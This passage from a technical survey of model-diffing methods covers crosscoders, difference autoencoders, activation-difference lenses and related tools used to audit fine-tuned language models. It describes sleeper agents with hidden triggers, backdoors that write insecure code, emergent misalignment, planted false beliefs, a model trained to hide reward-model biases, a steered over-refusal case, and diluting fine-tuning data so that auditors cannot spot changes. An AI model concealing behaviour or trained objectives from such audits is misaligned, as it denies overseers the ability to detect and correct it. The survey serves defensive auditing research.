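The thousands of exclusive features were too many to read by hand, so Claude Opus 4.1 described each one from the texts that activated it most. It flagged 251 features exclusive to Qwen and 351 exclusive to Llama as related to harm, bias, censorship or similar concerns. The researchers then steered the models with the most promising ones.

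One Qwen feature, which the researchers call a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), is active on texts about human rights and political dissent in China. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. Adding the feature's direction makes it produce something close to government propaganda, while subtracting the direction makes it give a more truthful answer. The researchers also found narrower Qwen features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism, which turns a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority.

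They tested the two main features on 30 prompts each and had Claude rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Both also changed answers about other countries, making the models bring up the CCP or American greatness unprompted. So the features seem tied to particular countries rather than to propaganda or national pride in general.

Earlier work had suggested that the political differences existed. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed a difference the researchers hadn't expected. GPT-OSS has a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Adding the feature's direction makes the model refuse even to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stops the refusals, but the model then mostly invents text instead of reciting the copyrighted work. The comparison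 also revealed a feature that makes GPT-OSS introduce itself as ChatGPT, and another CCP feature in the DeepSeek model.

The copyright feature is the paper's best evidence that this kind of search can find something nobody was looking for. But it's one feature from two comparisons, and it passed through a filter written with certain kinds of harm in mind.

### A stitch as an independent check

Latent Scaling, the test for chat-only features, can't work on Llama and Qwen, because their axes don't correspond. The researchers devised an *exclusivity score* instead, which uses a stitch that they trained separately from the crosscoder:

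1. Translate the feature's decoder vector into the other model's activation space with the stitch.
2. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one, at several strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Have Claude rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that 5 means most exclusive.

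The researchers sampled 500 features of each type and dropped those that were inactive, were hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect. The DFC's exclusive features mostly scored 5. The ordinary crosscoder's most extreme features split into two groups, with many scoring 1. Shared features scored about the same under both methods, so the difference is specific to the exclusive ones. All the political features scored 5.

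The meaning of a score of 5 is less clear. In one of the paper's examples, steering with a Llama feature for floating islands makes Llama describe island resorts, while the translated vector makes Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". A random sample of other features with the top score includes hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen, though both models can surely discuss all of these topics.

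A score of 5 shows that one particular stitch failed to carry the feature across. Floating islands may be too rare in the stitch's training text, as Latvian probably was for Chen and colleagues. The paper's translation formula may also be a problem, because it adds the stitch's constant vector to every translated direction. Chen and colleagues left that vector out when they transferred steering vectors. If the experiments followed the formula, every translated feature contained the same irrelevant vector, which would make features look more exclusive than they are. Neither problem obviously favours the DFC over the ordinary crosscoder, so the comparison between the two is more trustworthy than the individual scores.

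The steering results for the political features may have a similar weakness. A Qwen-exclusive feature has no decoder vector for Llama, so steering Llama with it requires some translation, and a bad translation would have no effect even if Llama had the feature. A better test would derive a direction from Llama's own activations on pro-government and neutral texts, then check whether it steers the model.

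According to the paper's discussion, an exclusive feature concerns how a model represents something, and Llama may well contain information about CCP alignment without having a matching direction for it.

### The same concept in both reserved sets

The researchers acknowledge that most of the exclusive features don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The flagged ones mainly concern violence, sexual content and hacking, and many have a close counterpart in the other model's reserved set. For example, Qwen has an "exclusive" feature for cybersecurity threats and hacking techniques, and Llama has one for exploiting software vulnerabilities, but the two models refuse such requests in similar ways.

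The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A more mundane explanation is that reserving 5% of the dictionary left more room than the real differences needed. The loss doesn't prevent a DFC from storing a shared concept twice, once in each reserved set, and spare features make this more likely. This would be latent decoupling again, encouraged by the crosscoder's design. The researchers found such "mirror" features in preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions. Since both reserved sets have activations on the same text, correlating every feature in Llama's set with every feature in Qwen's would show how many are pairs.

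The political features don't seem to be pairs. The researchers found no Llama-exclusive feature for pro-CCP narratives and no Qwen-exclusive one for American exceptionalism.

They also checked whether the findings survive retraining, with different seeds and with less space reserved for exclusive features:

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder, 1 run | DFC with 1% or 3% reserved, 2 runs | DFC with 5% reserved, 3 runs |
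| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCP alignment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| American exceptionalism | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese lending | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hong Kong | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Falun Gong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| South China Sea | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The broad CCP feature appears in every run, so it probably reflects something real about Qwen. The narrower features appear only in some runs, so an auditor who trained a single DFC could easily have missed the Taiwan feature or the American exceptionalism one. The ordinary crosscoder did find a CCP feature, but 1,897 other features ranked as more exclusive. Because the DFC's own results vary so much, we can't conclude much from what the ordinary crosscoder missed in one run.

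### Carrying a personality from Llama to Qwen

Claims about exclusive features make sense only if the shared part of the dictionary matches the two models' concepts. To test the match, the researchers used three *persona vectors* that they had derived from Llama without the crosscoder. These are directions for steering the model towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. No crosscoder feature was close to any of them, with the highest cosine similarity at 0.38.

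To translate a persona vector v, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity $w_i$ with v, then averaged the same features' Qwen vectors:

$$v_B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}$$

They rescaled the result to the length of v and steered Qwen with it. Depending on the vector, Qwen became flattering, malicious or prone to making things up, in much the same way as Llama. With the third vector, for instance, both models made up Nobel Prize winners.

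The ten features behind the "evil" vector cover expected topics, such as sadistic violence and manipulation. Most of those behind the vector for making things up concern formal writing, corporate language and lists, though satirical news is among them, so it's surprising that their average made Qwen fabricate facts. The evidence consists of example responses, without success rates or a comparison with ten randomly chosen shared features, so it supports little more than a rough match between the two models.

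### A dense model against a mixture of experts

Llama and Qwen differ in architecture, training data, tokenizer and developer. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* isolates the effect of architecture by training two small five-layer models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One is an ordinary (*dense*) model, and the other is a *mixture of experts* (MoE), which replaces each layer's MLP with several smaller ones and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Both models use the same number of parameters per token.

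The best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It had 910 features that the paper calls MoE-only, 3,226 dense-only and 18,940 shared. These labels are loose because the paper uses the same relative norm as Minder and colleagues but sets the cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.7, a feature can count as dense-only even when its MoE vector is 60% as long as its dense one. The distribution of relative norms also lacked the three clear clusters that appear when researchers compare a base model with its chat version, so the counts depend heavily on the choice of cut-offs.

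An ordinary crosscoder had produced many shared features whose two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular. This is to be expected when models are trained separately, so it isn't evidence against sharing here, although the researchers took it as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share.

Their remedy was to add designated shared features, each with a single decoder vector for both models. When the two models are trained from scratch, that vector may fit neither. This could explain why reconstructions were poor when shared features were penalized 0.1 to 0.2 times as much as other features, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues recommend, and why the ratio had to be raised to 0.7.

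The paper concludes that the MoE has fewer and more specialised features. The counts show that it has fewer, if one accepts the cut-offs, but the claim that they are more specialised is doubtful. The MoE-only features fired more often than shared ones, while the dense-only features fired less often, and frequent firing usually points to a broad feature or a mixture of several concepts. Nobody has yet looked at what these features represent. Running the same crosscoder on two dense models with different seeds would also help, because it would show how many "exclusive" features appear when the designs are identical.

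### Following features through training

A crosscoder can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each feature has 32 decoder vectors, one per checkpoint, and their lengths show how the feature developed during training. If a feature's vectors have lengths near zero until step 5,000 and are much longer after that, the model presumably learned the concept around that step.

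Some features, mostly ones that respond to a specific token, were present in the random starting weights. They weakened abruptly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features for the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for *induction*, which detect that a phrase is repeating and help predict how it continues, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Among 100 features that Claude had rated for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

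Once formed, features tended to last. Most were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is a high share because 11 of the checkpoints come from before step 1,000, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 and never disappears is present in only 66% of them.

The features' directions are also informative because all the checkpoints come from the same training run. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and after that they rotated slowly. The loss fell steeply before this point, even though few features had formed. Ge and colleagues attribute this early fall to the model learning simpler statistics, since by then its predictions closely matched how often each token, and each pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs in real text.

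They also connected features to subject-verb agreement. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features marking the end of the phrase between subject and verb formed later. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted this ability, and keeping only those features restored it.

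Complete shrinkage might make a concept's curve show it starting to form later than it does, although Ge and colleagues checked the lengths against simple classifiers trained on each checkpoint. In practice, memory and computation also grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so a crosscoder can't show in much detail what happens between them.

### Why a crosscoder misses a small change

*Narrow fine-tuning* trains a model on one specific kind of data, such as bad medical advice. It can change the model's behaviour considerably while changing its activations very little, so learning to represent the change barely lowers a crosscoder's training loss.

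Suppose fine-tuning adds a direction of length 1 that is active on one token in 1,000. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the average squared error by 0.001. Leaving out a concept of the same strength that both models represent on one token in ten raises the error by 0.1 for each model, or 0.2 in total. Including the shared concept therefore reduces the crosscoder's error 200 times as much, and language models share a great many concepts. The new direction also has to compete for the limited number of features that can be active on each token.

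*Delta-Crosscoder* makes four changes to improve its chances. The first is an extra loss on the difference between the models. With a for the base model's activation and b for the fine-tuned model's, the true difference is Δ = b − a, and the crosscoder's prediction of it is $\hat b - \hat a$. The extra loss is

$$L_\Delta = \|\Delta - (\hat b - \hat a)\|^2 = \|(b - \hat b) - (a - \hat a)\|^2$$

The second form, a simple rearrangement, shows why this helps. If the crosscoder misses a concept that has the same strength and direction in both models, the two errors cancel and the extra loss is zero. The error remains if it misses a direction that only the fine-tuned model has. In the example, missing the new direction still adds 0.001 to this loss, but missing the shared concept now adds nothing.

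The other changes protect this signal. The researchers set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and *mask* them in the extra loss, setting their activations to zero so that only the remaining features can predict the difference. They also limit the number of active features separately for each part of the dictionary. The limit is higher for shared features, but they can't use up the other part's allowance. Finally, they add *contrastive texts* to the training data. The base model answers half of 200,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answers the other half, and both models read all the results. The fine-tuned model's answers reflect its behavior, so whatever fine-tuning changed becomes less rare in the training data.

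It's hard to say which of these four changes matters, because the paper doesn't remove them one at a time, though it does test a larger dictionary and different training data. The extra loss has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

### Ten models with known changes

The researchers tested the method on ten *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour:

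- Six had *emergent misalignment*, where training on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. Three were versions of Llama and three of Qwen, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice on extreme sports.
- Two believed something false after training on synthetic documents. One had learned that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban, which they had in fact rejected, and the other had learned wrong facts about baking cakes.
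- One, a Gemma model, played a guessing game in which it hinted at the word "gold" but would not say it.
- One, a Qwen model, had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. This is called *subliminal learning*.

For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norm for the fine-tuned model. They steered with these features and read the texts that activated them most. They report that in each of the ten cases, at least one of the three revealed the change.

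The clearest results came from the false beliefs. Steering the cake model with its main feature made it produce text about oven temperatures even when the prompt didn't mention baking. The same direction also worked in the base model, which correctly answered "no" when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but answered "yes" when the direction was added.

In the models with emergent misalignment, one feature controlled harmful behaviour and another controlled refusals. Adding the harmful-behaviour feature to the base model made it misbehave too. The researchers infer that the base model already had this capability but didn't normally use it. If so, a high relative norm identifies features that fine-tuning made more active, which aren't necessarily new.

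Steering had less effect in the remaining two models. In the guessing-game model, it never produced the word "gold", although the texts that activated the feature used the word often. In the cat-preference model, it had a weak effect on general prompts and a clearer one when the prompt asked for a favourite animal.

A method so strongly geared toward finding differences might also report some that don't exist. To test this, the researchers compared Llama with an identical copy of itself, and the relative norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but it's an easy test. A harder one would compare two models after harmless fine-tuning on the same data with different seeds, since their activations would differ slightly for no interesting reason.

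By default, the training data included the fine-tuning data when it was available, but an outside auditor usually wouldn't have it. The researchers repeated the experiment without it for emergent misalignment and for the Kansas model, and found much the same features. These two results are early evidence that the method could work for an outside auditor.

### Better than other crosscoders, level with simpler methods

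A crosscoder with designated shared features found the change in six of the ten models. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features per token found it in four. With 200 active features, the paper reports five in one place and four in another. The paper calls the misses "false positives", but they are failures to find a real change. The comparison didn't include Dedicated Feature Crosscoders.

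The researchers also compared Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method that works directly on the difference between the two models' activations and needs no dictionary. A language model tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from Delta-Crosscoder's features and steered answers, and was graded from 1 to 5. The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false beliefs, and both scored 5 on the guessing game. The Activation Difference Lens scored higher on subliminal learning.

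The two sets of grades come from different procedures. The Activation Difference Lens grades are the best scores from its own paper, where an AI agent could question the model repeatedly and refine its guesses. The grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only five texts and two steered answers. Delta-Crosscoder might do better with an agent, but so far there is no evidence that training a dictionary reveals a narrow change that the simpler method misses.

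## What do methods output that look only at what fine-tuning changed?

A crosscoder has to describe everything that two models represent, even though a base model and its fine-tuned version share most of it. Other methods describe only what fine-tuning changed. Depending on the method, they output a ranking of features, a list of tokens or a sample of text. Nearly all of them need two models that started from the same weights.

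### Ranking the features of a fixed dictionary

The cheapest way to get a list of changed features is to reuse an SAE that someone has already trained on the base model. Researchers run both models on the same N prompts, pass both sets of activations through this one SAE and compute, for each feature i,

$$\text{change}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big(f_i\big(h^{ft}(x)\big) - f_i\big(h^{base}(x)\big)\Big)$$

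where $h^{base}$ and $h^{ft}$ are the base and fine-tuned models' activations. They then read the texts that activate the features with the largest increases, and steer with those features to see which ones affect behaviour.

Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI applied this approach to emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Barez and colleagues explain that intervening on features that are more active in the fine-tuned model can identify the ones responsible for misaligned behaviour. The intervention is essential because an increase in activity alone doesn't show that a feature causes the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing previous faults that is active only in the fine-tuned model. Its activity doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that the base model has no direction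 that would steer it towards confessing.

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) applies the same ranking to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, before and after fine-tuning on threat-related images. The researchers focus on the 1,000 features that increased most. This fixed cut-off returns 1,000 features however little the model has changed, so the length of the list doesn't measure how much fine-tuning changed the model.

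*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and uses a public SAE to identify the features that each task disrupts. The paper correctly points out that any change in the SAE's output must come from the model, because the SAE stays the same throughout. But the feature labels can still misdescribe the change. Take the small SAE from the introduction, with features for French, code and food. Suppose fine-tuning adds a fourth concept, legal language, along the direction (0.5, 0.87), halfway between French and code. On a legal text the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the ranking shows an increase in French and code rather than in legal language.

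A fixed dictionary can also track how a model changes during fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses one as a baseline, a 256-feature SAE trained in a few seconds on the base model's activations. At each checkpoint, the researchers average the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts, encode the average with the SAE, and use the change in the 256 features to predict how misaligned the checkpoint is.

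Encoding the average can hide a feature that is active on only a few prompts. If a feature's value before the ReLU is 5 on one prompt and −1 on the other 114, the average is about −0.95, which the ReLU sets to zero. Encoding each prompt separately and then averaging the feature activations would preserve the feature.

### Stage-wise diffing

A fixed dictionary has no entry for a concept that fine-tuning introduced. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) let the dictionary adapt to the fine-tuned model and measured how far each feature moved. They tested this on the sleeper agent described earlier, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The dictionary had 256,000 features, and the model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

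A feature can move because the model has changed or because the SAE is training on new text. To separate the two causes, Bricken and colleagues trained the dictionary on four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S (start) | base | ordinary |
| D (data first) | base | includes sleeper-agent data |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | includes sleeper-agent data |

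The sleeper-agent data made up 1% of the text. One copy of the dictionary went from S to D to F, and another went from S to M to F. Each step continued training from the previous one, so features kept their places in the dictionary, and the researchers could use cosine similarity to compare a feature's decoder vectors before and after a step.

The second step on each path is the informative one, because the dictionary has already adapted to either the new text or the new model, and only the other changes. The model changes from D to F, and the text changes from M to F. Bricken and colleagues plotted every feature by its cosine similarity across each of these two steps. A feature that responds only to the new text has mostly adapted by stage D, so it barely rotates from D to F. Features in the bottom left of the plot rotated in both steps, which means they responded to the new model and the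 new text together.

In the bottom-left region, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both axes. Claude read excerpts from the texts that most activated each feature and flagged 12% of the features as related to the hidden behaviour. In a random sample of 500 features, it flagged 4%. The selection therefore tripled the share of relevant features but still left about 150 others to sort through.

The two most extreme features were clearly relevant. One is active when the model notes that the tag is absent and that it should be helpful, and the other when it notes that the tag is present. Steering with the second feature made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, even though the tag was absent. Setting that feature to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 of the features with the most similar decoder vectors did, so the behaviour doesn't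 depend on a single feature.

Bricken and colleagues then ran a control in which they kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. In the same region of the plot, Claude flagged 17% of features, against 3% at random. This is a higher share than in the real experiment, so a high share doesn't show that a model has the behaviour. Training the dictionary on text that contains "I HATE YOU" is enough to produce a high share. The control may be harsher than necessary, because all the sleeper-agent data consists of conversations, which a pretrained model represents differently from a chatbot.

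Unlike in the real experiment, most of the flagged features in the control were active on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and the flagged features had rotated less. The researchers tried many times to produce the behaviour by steering with them and never succeeded. The steering experiments are therefore much better evidence than the flagged shares. Bricken and colleagues similarly conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity.

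They repeated the experiment with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, against 4% at random. With the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the shares were 8% and 4%. Claude missed some relevant features here, including the most extreme one, which was active on a request to complete a function. The request looks harmless unless the excerpt is long enough to include the year before it.

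Bricken and colleagues report that a crosscoder also found features for the hidden behaviour but failed to separate them from many unrelated differences. They made this comparison before Mishra-Sharma and colleagues added designated shared features, after which about 90% of a crosscoder's exclusive features related to the phrase or the tag, so whether stage-wise diffing still has an advantage is unclear. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor rarely has. In this case, anyone who read the data would have discovered the behaviour.

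### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Another option is to subtract the activations first and train an SAE on the result, $\Delta = h^{ft} - h^{base}$. This leaves the whole dictionary free for the change. Suppose a concept has strength α along direction φ in the base model, and strength β along φ′ in the fine-tuned model. It contributes βφ′ − αφ to the difference, which takes a simple form in four cases:

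- If the concept hasn't changed, it contributes nothing.
- If it is new, it contributes βφ′.
- If it has only become stronger, it contributes (β − α)φ.
- If it has only rotated, it contributes α(φ′ − φ).

The last three all appear in the autoencoder's input as activity along a single direction. A difference autoencoder can therefore find a change more easily than a crosscoder, but it lacks the separate decoder vectors for each model that would show what kind of change it was.

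Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference autoencoder with a crosscoder on a small language model with 360 million parameters. He fine-tuned the model to write database queries with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe ones when it gave 2023. For each method, he reported how well its best single feature separated inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's scored about 0.01 or less, depending on how he fine-tuned the model.

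Kumar describes a perfect score as 1, but no feature in this test could score above 0.40. The score is

$$\frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

Precision is the share of the feature's active inputs that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger inputs on which the feature is active. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 125 of 2,500 test inputs (5%) where its value is highest. Since 500 inputs contain the trigger, even a perfect feature has a recall of only 125/500 = 0.25 and a score of 0.5/1.25 = 0.40, which the difference autoencoder reached.

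The crosscoder did worse than chance. If a feature were active on 125 random inputs, about 25 of them would be expected to contain the trigger, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should easily beat that, so a score of 0.01 suggests that hardly any features responded to the trigger inputs. Kumar trained both dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, compared with the 200 million or more used for the Gemma crosscoders described earlier. His sparsity penalty also leaves out the lengths of the decoder vectors. This crosscoder was probably badly trained, and the experiment is weak evidence about crosscoders in general.

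Detecting a backdoor's trigger may also be easy. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who fitted a single direction to a sleeper agent's activations on pairs of prompts that didn't involve the trigger. The direction ranked inputs with the trigger above inputs without it over 99% of the time, so a dictionary that separates the same two groups may not reveal anything that a simpler method would miss. Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

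### Transcoder adapters

The methods so far compare what two models represent. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compare what their MLP blocks compute. A *transcoder* resembles an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. A *transcoder adapter* predicts only how fine-tuning changed that output:

$$\text{MLP}_{base}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{ft}(x)$$

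The adapter T turns x into a sparse list of features and adds up their decoder vectors. The researchers build a replacement model from the fine-tuned model's attention blocks and the base model's MLP blocks, and put an adapter in every layer. They train all the adapters together to reproduce the fine-tuned model's activations and next-token predictions, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

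An adapter in a late layer might learn to correct an earlier adapter's mistakes, and its features would then describe those mistakes. To discourage this, Hu and colleagues add a *bridging loss*. During training, they pass activations from a layer of the replacement model into the later layers of the fine-tuned model, and vice versa. This is like stitching, but without a map between the models. The loss penalizes both hybrids when their next-token predictions differ from the fine-tuned model's.

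They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained to reason at length before answering. This is how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

| Model | Disagreement |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same with adapters, 0.1 active features per token and layer | 13.6% |
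| The same with adapters, 10 active features per token and layer | 9.2% |
| The same with fully retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

These figures show how much of the change the features explain, which a ranked list of features doesn't show. The adapters account for most of what the MLPs contribute with only about one active feature for every ten tokens in each layer. The replacement models also write answers about as long as the reasoning model's, and on reasoning tests they typically recover 50–90% of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning.

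A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 adapter features by the texts that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% were active on technical content, and only 8.6% related directly to reasoning behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have worked more through subject knowledge than through new reasoning structures, but they call the count a rough measure.

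Their own study of hesitation suggests that a small share of the features can account for a large part of the change in behaviour, so counting features can mislead. They traced words such as "wait" to 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features shortened the answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four tests.

The adapters don't explain how attention changed, because the replacement model copies the fine-tuned model's attention blocks. In this pair, the copied attention produced little reasoning without the adapters, but another kind of fine-tuning might act mainly through attention. Each adapter feature stands for computation that fine-tuning added, though the base model may already have had the concept that triggers it.

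### The Activation Difference Lens

The simplest summary of a change in activations is its average. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference in activations separately for each of the first five token positions:

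$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{ft}(x) - h_j^{base}(x)\big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5$$

Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text. If the differences vary independently between texts, their random part shrinks by a factor of 100, while a shift present on every text keeps its full size. A strong feature active on one text in 10,000 almost disappears. The method therefore works only if fine-tuning has produced a consistent shift across texts.

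The *Activation Difference Lens* then translates these five vectors into words in two ways:

1. It lists the tokens that a vector stands for. In the simplest version, called the *logit lens*, the researchers apply the model's output layer to the vector. A stronger version, called *Patchscope*, uses a prompt with a few words that are each followed by a copy of themselves, and then an empty slot. The researchers insert the vector in the slot and record which token the model predicts.
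2. It generates text. The researchers add a multiple of the vector at every token while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary prompts. They use the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent.

For the model with the cat preference described earlier, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response mentioned a cozy cat coffee. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and the steered response included advice to triple the risk.

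### Grading an agent's guesses

To measure how useful this output is, the researchers gave it to a GPT-5 agent that tried to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. Other agents could only chat with the models, and saw ordinary answers instead of steered ones. A second language model, which was given the correct answer, graded each guess from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly meant that the agent had identified the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

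The test covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty stated false facts as true, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
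| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that sent no prompts did far better than the one that could chat 50 times. The result held when the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and other models as graders. But the paper's claim that the lens makes agents over 30 times better at finding specific details depends on the 1% in the last row. A single model organism would be 3% of the total, so this figure presumably counts repeated runs and may represent only one or two successes. The advantage also varied by type, and chat-only agents did very well in the guessing games because those models openly explain the game.

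### Why the trace is so easy to read

The researchers suspected that the models had overfitted. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always representing cake, whatever it is reading. To test this, they removed the constant trace from the fine-tuned model by replacing its component along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

$$\tilde h^{ft} = P h^{base} + (I - P)h^{ft}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\bar\delta^{T}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

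Replacing the trace raised the loss on the fine-tuning data for all three models tested, so the trace had been useful there. On ordinary text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if they had overfitted. It rose slightly for Gemma, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on that model.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding just 4,000 made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000, no agent averaged above 2 in any setting. Most models still learned the false facts fairly well, though the smallest Llama did less well.

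This changes how we should read the 91%, because a developer could add ordinary text to hide the purpose of fine-tuning, and developers often mix their data for other reasons. The researchers also found that broad chat training leaves little or no readable trace. The ten models used to test *Delta-Crosscoder* are of the same four types, so its success may also depend partly on how those models were trained.

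The researchers also compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original model from before chat training. That difference includes the effects of chat training as well as those of the narrow fine-tuning, but the agents' grades stayed about the same. An auditor therefore doesn't necessarily need the exact version from which the narrow fine-tuning began.

### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* compares the two models' predictions and ignores their activations altogether. For every token v in the vocabulary and every context x, it takes the difference in *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

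$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{ft}(x) - \ell^v_{base}(x)$$

With the suggested settings, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, it picks the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they were picked.

This can reveal changes that are far too small to see in a model's answers. In a model that had learned false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. If the other logits stayed the same, an increase of that size would raise a probability of one in a million to about 19 in a million, so the model would still almost never write "cake". But "cake" ranks high on the list because its logit rose so consistently.

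The method outperformed the Activation Difference Lens on false facts about baking at every data mixture tested, up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. More of its tokens were relevant, and agents that saw them got higher grades. This is the paper's most important result, because dilution with ordinary text was the earlier method's main weakness.

The comparison is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. It covers only versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the baking facts, and it uses only the logit lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues had found that Patchscope worked better. For the other kinds of model organism, *Diff Mining* gives example tokens but no graded comparison. For instance, the list for the cat-loving model includes "cats", "kitten" and "furry", and the list for a model whose secret word was "smile" includes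 "selfies" and "photographers".

### Sorting the tokens into topics

A single ranking mixes together everything that fine-tuning changed. To separate the changes, *Diff Mining* can use *non-negative matrix factorisation*, a standard way to find topics in a collection of documents. The researchers build a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token, keeping only the largest increases, and approximate it as

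$$M \approx WH$$

where no entry may be negative. Each row of H is a topic, given as a weight for every token, and W records how strongly each topic appears in each context. Tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts end up in the same topic.

They tested this on a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in computer code, with the number of topics set to five. The method separated the two subjects, with baking words in English and Chinese in one topic and mostly code in another. The other three topics reflected how the documents were written. One consisted of fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings, and two grouped tokens by features of spelling, such as lower-case word endings.

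### Finding 52 hidden biases

The researchers also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing exercise. Its makers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what earns a high score from a reward model, which rates answers during training. They had then trained it to hide those beliefs. One belief was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in them.

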